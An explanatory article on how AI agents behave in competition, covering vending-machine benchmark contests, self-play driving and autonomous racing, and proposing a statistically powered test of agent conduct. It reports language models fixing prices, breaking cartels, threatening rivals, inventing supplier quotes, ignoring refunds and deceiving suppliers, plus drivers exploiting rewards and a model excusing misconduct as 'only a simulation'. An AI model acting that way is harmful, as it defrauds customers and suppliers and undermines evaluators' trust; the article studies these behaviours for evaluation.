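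The potential gain from undercutting explains the betrayal. Suppose customers buy Q bottles a day and always choose the cheapest machine. Under the agreement, each of the three sellers makes 0.65 × Q/3, or about 0.22Q dollars. A seller that undercuts by a cent makes 0.64Q, nearly three times as much. Once the others match the cut, each seller makes only 1.5% less than under the agreement. Breaking the deal therefore costs almost nothing unless the others respond with a much deeper cut or the management intervenes. In these games, the management accepted complaints but never acted on them.

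Opus 5 broke 11 agreements in the July contest, Sol broke 2 and Kimi K3 broke 1. Opus 5 also offered rivals wholesale discounts for charging the retail prices it wanted, and threatened a price war if they refused. It made up cheaper offers from other suppliers to lower its costs. It still earned less than Sol.

The June contest had a similar result. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the only model that started price-fixing finished behind the one that refused every offer. The company then ran other business simulations, in which Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two were equally inclined to collude, a gap that wide would occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude. But the share of its emails that tried to coordinate was also more than double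 Opus 4.8's.

Some evidence suggests that restraint lowers earnings. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 formed fewer cartels and earned less than earlier Claude models, and it found no deception. But models also differ in other ways, such as how well they choose stock and prices, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of honesty.

The solo version is a better control for rivalry, although it has no rivals to collude with. Opus 5 also ignored refund requests from customers it owed money in its solo runs, so at least this behavior did not depend on having a competitor. In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that all three models deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 made a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Suppliers are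 not rivals, and a model has the same reason to cheat them when it has no competitors.

Competition reduced what the models earned. Average earnings in the Arena were lower than when the models ran alone, by 27% for GPT-6 Sol, 25% for Grok 4.7 and 12% for Opus 5.5. The smaller profits may have encouraged price-fixing in the earlier contests, much as scarce apples encouraged shooting. However, Andon Labs has not published a test that varies the number of customers while keeping the models the same.

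Awareness of the simulation complicates all these results. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then proposed it later in the same run. It also wrote that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson said that an evaluator can't tell whether such a model would treat real customers the same way. The contests are good evidence that current models can devise and break cartels without step-by-step instructions, but weak evidence of how often they would do so in a real shop. Each contest also had only four to six games, too few to rank the models with much confidence.

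### Driving with no prize for finishing first

Simulated road drivers also compete, because two cars cannot use the same piece of road at once. But each has its own destination, and both lose in a crash. In 2025, researchers at Apple trained such drivers by self-play in a system called Gigaflow, without recordings of human driving. According to *SHRED* (2026), a single policy controlled the cars, pedestrians and cyclists. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reports that training lasted ten days and covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, and describes the resulting policies as robust.

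The method included varying the reward function's weights during training, so the policy learned to drive in many styles and was exposed to all of them in traffic. A single policy therefore provided the kind of variety that league play gets from many policies.

Variety in training seems to matter more than the amount. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* trained drivers for up to 100 billion steps with one of two fixed rewards. The simpler reward covered reaching the goal, colliding and leaving the road, and the other added terms such as comfort and keeping to the lane. Neither rewarded a driver for arriving before the others. The researchers measured at-fault collisions in traffic with similar self-trained drivers and in traffic that used a standard formula for following the car ahead. Good driving in the familiar traffic did not carry over to the unfamiliar traffic, and more training did not close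 the gap.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), an attempt to build on Gigaflow, had similar trouble. It trained policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with the aim of eventually using one in real traffic. The policies got through junctions without collisions in scenarios the researchers constructed, and almost always turned from the correct lane. But they did worse than Gigaflow on two standard benchmarks. They ignored stop signs, exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines, and relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate.

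That last fault could make a car dangerous even though it isn't trying to beat anyone and gets no reward for doing so. In self-play, the other cars have also learned to avoid crashes, so pulling out in front of one is usually safe. The same habit could cause a crash with a person who brakes more slowly. *SPACeR* (2025) argues more generally that policies trained to maximise reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people.

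Road driving therefore shows that agents can share scarce space without learning to attack each other, but it does not show why. The drivers had no reward for finishing ahead, and they were also penalized for collisions. Nobody in these studies trained the same drivers with a bonus for arriving first, so their results do not show how much the missing incentive contributed.

### Four mechanisms

The studies use different agents and tasks and measure different kinds of harm, so the size of the effect in one is weak evidence of its size in another. Their incentives are easier to compare.

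| | Gathering | Audience contests | Vending machines | Road driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Apples, varied by the experimenters | One winner for each choice | Customers at one location | Road space |
| Reward for relative success | None | Yes, since only the preferred message counted | None, since each model's score was its own balance | None |
| Someone who can be misled | No | An audience that saw only the messages | Suppliers and rival sellers | No, though drivers exploited a flaw in the reward |
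| Penalty for harm | None | None in training | Management never acted | Yes, for collisions |

Scarcity has the best experimental support as a cause of aggression, because Leibo and colleagues changed it while keeping the agents and the rules the same. But scarcity cannot be sufficient, since road space is scarce at a busy junction and the self-trained drivers mostly shared it. An agent has a motive to harm a rival that takes something it could use, but it must also gain more from the harm than it loses by causing it.

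AI agents can harm others without being rewarded for relative success. The apple gatherers and the vending-machine models attacked or cheated others although they were scored on their own results. Price-fixing even works against relative success, because every cartel member gains at the customers' expense. Only the audience contests rewarded one message for beating another, and they don't show whether a lone seller would have learned the same lies.

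The form the harm takes depends on whether the agent has an audience it can mislead. An agent that collects apples has no one to deceive, so it shoots its rivals instead. A seller whose customers can't check the goods can invent a feature, and a supplier that can't see other suppliers' prices will believe a false quote. El and Zou expect that real users with outside knowledge might punish some of these fabrications, which would weaken the incentive to fabricate without changing the competition.

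Penalties were weak in every case where harm spread. The road drivers are the only group in the table whose training penalised the main harm directly, and they came closest to behaving well. This is only a correlation across four very different settings, though it agrees with Wurman and colleagues' tests of GT Sophy without collision penalties. A comparable test in the Arena would be simple to run. It would use the same models and the same street, but management would sometimes read the emails and fine sellers who fix prices.

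## What an overtaking contest measures and what it does not

Fining vending-machine models would show how they respond to penalties in a shop, but not whether a model that forces rivals off a racetrack would also fix prices. Predicting one from the other requires a race result that reflects something about the agent, rather than its car, its rivals or the rules. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. A lap time measures pace almost by definition, but an overtaking contest is a much less direct measure of strategic reasoning, aggression or competitiveness.

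Suppose a car forces its way past a rival and wins, and a spectator concludes that AI agents are cunning and ruthless competitors. The conclusion rests on four premises:

1. Winning an overtaking contest takes strategic reasoning.
2. The car's conduct comes from its decisions, and not from its pace, its sensors or delays in its software.
3. The conduct reflects a lasting tendency of the agent, and not just the reward and opponents that its designers chose.
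4. The tendency carries over to other tasks.

### Winning with a simple forecast

The Technical University of Munich (TUM) won A2RL's first four-car final, in 2024, with software that did no game theory. *Head-to-Head autonomous racing at the limits of handling in the A2RL challenge* (Hoffmann, Sagmeister and colleagues, 2026) describes how it worked. The software predicted a single path for each rival, based on the racing line. If a rival was 40% of the way from the racing line to the edge of the track, the software predicted that it would stay at 40%, and it projected the rival's speed in a similar way. The planner then generated many four-second paths for its own car, discarded those the car could not drive, and chose the one that scored best on such things as distance from the racing line and the risk of a collision. The rival's predicted path was the same whichever path the planner chose.

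TUM started the final in third place, and its recovery depended heavily on speed. The cars began on cold tyres, and TUM had a map of the grip at each part of the track and a model of how the tyres warmed up, so its car could drive faster in those conditions than its rivals could. That speed soon let it catch the cars ahead and gave its planner the opportunity to find the winning pass on the inside of turn 5.

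The premise is therefore false as it stands, but it is plausible that reasoning about a rival helps when pace does not settle the contest. TUM's experience gives this some support. In the attack-and-defend event before the final, its car predicted that the rival would head for the inside of the corner and planned to follow it through turns 6 and 7. The rival braked earlier than predicted and the cars crashed. Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that one predicted path per rival is not enough, because the rival's plan depends on the path their own car takes. They suggest that game theory could handle this in future.

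However, the crash is weak evidence for that remedy. A planner that allowed for several possible braking points might have left a larger gap without modeling what the rival expected it to do. Handling uncertainty about a rival is useful in a race, but it does not amount to strategic reasoning.

At the January 2026 drone championship, TII Racing won the event for the fastest lap on an empty course, at 12.032 seconds, while MAVLAB was 0.8 seconds slower but won the main race between several drones (A2RL, 2026). This suggests that racing against other drones rewards something besides speed, though that could be reliability or luck as easily as reasoning. An experimenter could test whether reasoning helps a particular agent by replacing its forecast of the rival with a cruder one and running the same races again. If the results hardly change, the contest did not require the better forecast.

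### What identical cars leave unequal

WAM reports that every team at Imola used the same EAV-25 hardware, "making software the decisive performance factor". The shared hardware rules out the most obvious alternative explanation for a pass, a more powerful engine.

The agents in an overtaking contest may not have equally good information. *A2RL Vmax* (Klemp, Ebner and colleagues, 2026) compiles sensor recordings from all eight teams in the 2024 competition. Teams could choose and configure their own sensors, and four recorded lidar scans 20 times a second while the other four recorded them 10 times a second. If one car closes on another at 20 metres a second, the gap shrinks by one metre between scans at the faster rate and two metres at the slower rate. TUM won the final using the slower rate, so scan rate evidently did not decide the result. The sensors were also aligned slightly differently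 on each car, partly because of rubber pads that reduced vibration.

The rear wing blocked part of the lidar's view, which reached only about 60 metres behind the car. A car gaining 30 metres a second closes that gap in two seconds. A defender that moves across late may therefore have only just detected the attacker, unless its software also uses radar to cover the blind spots, as TUM's did.

A spectator could mistake several of TUM's design choices for temperament. The team assigned lower grip to parts of the track away from the racing line, where debris might collect and the team had less data, which made the car more cautious when it left the line to pass. Because the rules gave the leader right of way, the car ignored a rival behind it unless the rival was close and far enough to one side to count as attempting a pass. The software also had to obey instructions from race control, including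 whether it was allowed to overtake, so a car that stayed behind may have lacked permission to pass.

If a controller ignores delays in computing and steering, the resulting error could also look like a deliberate shove when another car is alongside. *Delay-aware Robust Control for Safe Autonomous Driving and Racing* (2022) illustrates the error, though with only two laps by a simulated car without rivals. The car hit the boundary at a sharp turn when the controller ignored the delays, but stayed on the track and finished the lap 0.12 seconds sooner when the controller compensated for them.

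Amaritei and colleagues compare the 277-millisecond delay in their student car with the roughly 330 milliseconds that elite racing drivers take to press a button after a visual signal. They warn that the figures are not equivalent, since an experienced driver often knows what is likely to happen next. The average delay also doesn't show how slow the slowest responses are. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) argues that these often determine whether a racing car stays stable, and recommends publishing the whole spread of delays.

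Suppose a program needs 50 milliseconds for 99 of every 100 plans and 300 milliseconds for the other one. The average is 52.5 milliseconds, only 2.5 milliseconds more than the usual time. At 70 metres a second, about the top speed of TUM's car, the car travels 3.5 metres while the program computes an ordinary plan and 21 metres while it computes a slow one. At 20 plans a second, a slow plan would occur about every five seconds, so some would fall in the middle of a pass.

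Someone deciding whether to let a car race can treat sensor settings and slow software as part of the agent, because the rival suffers the same damage whether the car attacked it or detected it late. But a lidar delay would not affect the agent in a price negotiation, so anyone who wants to predict its conduct elsewhere has to separate its decisions from the effects of its sensors and slow software. This is fairly easy in a simulator. Experimenters can give every agent the same data and then add delay or noise in steps, as *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap* recommends for finding the point where a car's driving breaks down. If an agent's dangerous moves disappear when the delay is removed, they were probably mistakes.

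### A tendency or a setting?

After the attack-and-defend crash, TUM simulated various overtaking scenarios with different settings for how its car dealt with rivals, to avoid a similar crash in the final. Any recklessness seen in the first event may therefore have reflected settings that lasted only a few days. Learned agents can also be adjusted. The Gran Turismo agent built by Capobianco and colleagues appears more or less aggressive when a user changes two numbers, and GT Sophy's designers could make agents timid by changing only their training opponents. In these cases, an agent's conduct seems to reflect the choices of the people who configured or trained it.

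A trained network usually doesn't change during a race, so the habits its reward produced in training remain even though the reward no longer affects it. People's habits also come partly from past rewards and the people around them, and they are still habits. A tendency can also be real even if it depends on the situation, such as always giving way once a rival draws level. So where an agent's conduct came from matters less here than whether it persists when the rivals and incentives change.

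The table gives invented contact rates for two agents.

| | Against a rival that yields | Against a rival that blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 2% | 12% |
| Agent B | 6% | 8% |

Both agents average 7%, but B looks rougher in a league where most rivals yield, and A looks rougher in one where most rivals block. No single aggression score could describe both agents well. If B's rate against blocking rivals were 16% instead of 8%, B would be rougher in both leagues, and it would be reasonable to call B more aggressive in general.

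Running more races with the same agent cannot show whether a training method produces aggressive agents. Geles and colleagues measured the conduct of 20 policies precisely by running 64,000 simulated drone races, but their comparison of training methods rests on only four policies per method.

### From the track to other tasks

Most racing agents can only race. The drone policy trained by Geles and colleagues receives 39 numbers about its own movement and the next two gates, plus six about each rival. It outputs four numbers that set the drone's thrust and its rotation about three axes. It cannot read an email or quote a price, so it makes no sense to ask whether it would cheat a supplier.

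Racing also permits tactics that would be wrong elsewhere. Drivers who enter a race accept that others may block them, feint and profit from their mistakes. On a public road, blocking a car that is trying to pass is dangerous, and its driver never agreed to a contest. An agent that defends hard on the track and gives way on the road would behave well in both places. Hard racing within the rules is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would behave outside racing.

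Cheating in a race would be more informative, because it would suggest that the agent ignores rules when breaking them gives it an advantage. But this applies only if the agent had some way of knowing the rule. Nobody had given the rules of racing to the early versions of GT Sophy that crashed into rivals.

Lessons from training a racing agent may apply in other settings even when the agent itself cannot be used there. Geles and colleagues argue that training among varied agents should also produce safe behaviour in warehouses, urban air traffic, and search and rescue. This prediction is reasonable, but they did not test it. Gan and Labi (2026) make a similar case for motorways in *High-Speed Driverless Racing*, since races let engineers test extreme situations that would be too risky on public roads. They caution that differences between racetracks and roads, and between race cars and ordinary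 vehicles, limit what engineers can learn. How an agent races is a much weaker basis for predicting how it would bargain or sell, because those tasks don't involve moving safely through shared space as all these uses do.

A general-purpose model that could both race and trade would allow a direct test. None of the experiments described so far tested one model in both a race and another competitive task, although such a study may exist. GPT-4o wrote reward functions for agents in Gran Turismo, but separate networks did the driving. A language model would probably be too slow to steer a race car, but it could choose when to attack, wait or yield while a conventional controller drove. The same model could then run a vending machine.

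### What racing leaves out and what it offers

An ordinary race would leave out much of what matters when AI agents compete, even if a general-purpose model were driving. The racing agents described so far could not talk to their rivals. They could mislead a rival for a second or two with a feint, but they could not threaten, make a false promise or offer a share of the points. The agents running vending machines depended on such messages to fix prices.

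A race also gives observers little opportunity to detect a secret aim. Everyone knows the cars are supposed to finish ahead, and an observer would notice another aim only if it affected the driving. Experimenters could add a test of detection by secretly instructing one car to help another, then asking observers to identify the pair. The one-tenth-scale car that dropped back to hold up its teammate's rivals would have puzzled an observer who did not know about the team.

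Overtaking also has a short time scale. TUM's planner looked four seconds ahead, whereas a seller might accept months of losses to drive a competitor out of business. An agent in a race can attack or wait, but it cannot refuse to compete or suggest that the cars cooperate. Outside racing, the choice of whether to compete may matter more than anything an agent does once the contest has begun.

In return, racing carries physical risk. A2RL's full-size cars have about 550 horsepower, and Hoffmann and colleagues say that each accident stresses the parts further and makes later failures more likely. The team bears this risk, though. Amaritei and colleagues point out that an autonomous driver cannot hurt itself, so it may attempt moves that a human would not. They suggest a training penalty that grows with the violence of a crash, to make the contest with human drivers more even.

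A pass succeeds or fails within seconds, and a simulator can repeat the same encounter thousands of times with one thing changed. Written rules, though incomplete, give judges a standard that the vending-machine market lacked. Racing also allows direct comparison with expert humans. At A2RL's drone championship, the world champion MinChan Kim beat an autonomous drone in a best-of-nine series that went to the deciding race. The autonomous drones there relied on vision, which makes the comparison with a human pilot fairer than in the races against Marvin Schaepper, where cameras around the hall tracked every drone.

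### A better test

A championship is designed to find a winner. A test of conduct needs a different design, with most of the racing in simulation:

1. Match the agents' pace. Time each one alone and slow the faster ones until they are equal in every part of the track, on both cold and warm tyres. Equal lap times are not enough, because one car may gain on the straights what it loses in the corners. Give every agent the same sensor data and the same delays.
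2. Race every agent against every other and against a copy of itself, and swap the starting places. Six agents make 15 pairs, or 30 match-ups with both starting orders, plus six races between copies. The agents should come from different developers.
3. Vary the cost of a crash, the scoring, and whether the agent leads or trails. Scoring could reward only the winner in some races and every finisher in others.
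4. Include a rival that always yields when a car draws level and another that cheats, for example by blocking twice or braking on a straight. Afterwards, race each agent against an honest rival again to see whether its conduct has changed.
5. Have judges decide who was at fault without knowing which agent drove which car or what the incentives were. They should watch the replays in random order, with the cars in neutral colours. At least two people should judge each incident, and the researchers should publish how often they agreed.
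6. Report contacts per close encounter, and count at-fault contacts separately. Define a close encounter before the racing starts, for example as two cars within one car length of each other for at least half a second.

TUM's simulations illustrate why it matters to use agents from several developers. All the simulated rivals ran TUM's software. The team varied their settings, but the rivals kept many of the same habits, so TUM's car might have learned little about other teams' cars. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that teams share a simulator. WAM reports that A2RL already runs a simulated competition on digital copies of four circuits, which would provide some of what a shared simulator requires.

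The agents must also receive information about the crash penalty and the scoring. Without it, they cannot respond when either changes, and unchanged driving would show only that they lacked the information. Retraining the agent for each condition would avoid this problem, but the test would then measure the training method rather than the agent. Similarly, the later race against an honest rival is useful only for agents that remember the cheating rival, because an agent with no memory of earlier events cannot hold a grudge.

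Counting contacts per encounter instead of per race can reverse a ranking. Suppose in 100 races, one agent has 10 contacts in 1,000 close encounters and another has 5 contacts in 100 encounters. The first has twice as many contacts per race, but its rate per encounter is 1%, against 5% for the second. Researchers should also publish the number of encounters, because an agent could lower its rate by driving alongside slow rivals without touching them.

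### How many races?

Suppose researchers want to know whether making crashes cheaper raises the share of races with a crash from 5% to 10%. They might accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The second figure is the test's *power*. The number of races needed in each condition is approximately

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²,

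where p₁ = 0.05, p₂ = 0.10 and p̄ is their average, 0.075. The numbers 1.96 and 0.842 come from the chosen error rate and power. The result is about 435 races in each condition, or 870 in all.

Varying three incentives with two levels each gives eight conditions, but researchers would not necessarily need 435 races for each condition. They could divide 870 races among the eight conditions and still compare all the races with a small crash penalty against all those with a large one. They would need roughly four times as many races to find out whether the effect of a smaller penalty differs by 5 percentage points between leading and trailing cars.

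The races must also be independent. Ten encounters in one race involve the same cars, tyres and settings, so they provide less information than ten encounters in separate races. If the correlation between encounters in the same race is 0.1, the researchers need 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many encounters, so matching 435 independent encounters would take about 827, or 83 races with ten encounters each.

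No full-size league comes close to these numbers. A2RL's race at Imola counts as one race, and a league with ten races a season would take 87 years to reach 870. An agent that finished five independent races without a crash could still have a high crash rate, since an agent that crashes in 45% of its races has a 5% chance of finishing all five.

Real drone races are easier to stage, but the published samples are still small. Geles and colleagues flew 18 races with more than one drone, nine of them against Schaepper. Kim's series went to a ninth race, which implies a score of 5–4. If the races are treated as independent, that score is compatible with a true win rate for Kim of about 21% to 86%.

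Testing whether conduct carries over to other tasks requires many models as well as many races. If researchers scored each model on aggression on the track and on cheating in a simulated market, they would need about 29 models to detect a correlation of 0.5 between the two scores with the same power and error rate. Models from the same company tend to resemble one another, so 29 models might amount to far fewer independent cases.

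Simulation can supply the large number of encounters needed, and small real cars could help check the results. One-tenth-scale cars are cheap enough to race head-to-head with few restrictions. At ten minutes per encounter, including resetting the cars, 870 encounters would take 145 hours. Full-size cars could then repeat a few situations to check whether agents make the same choices at 250 km/h, when a mistake can destroy the car.
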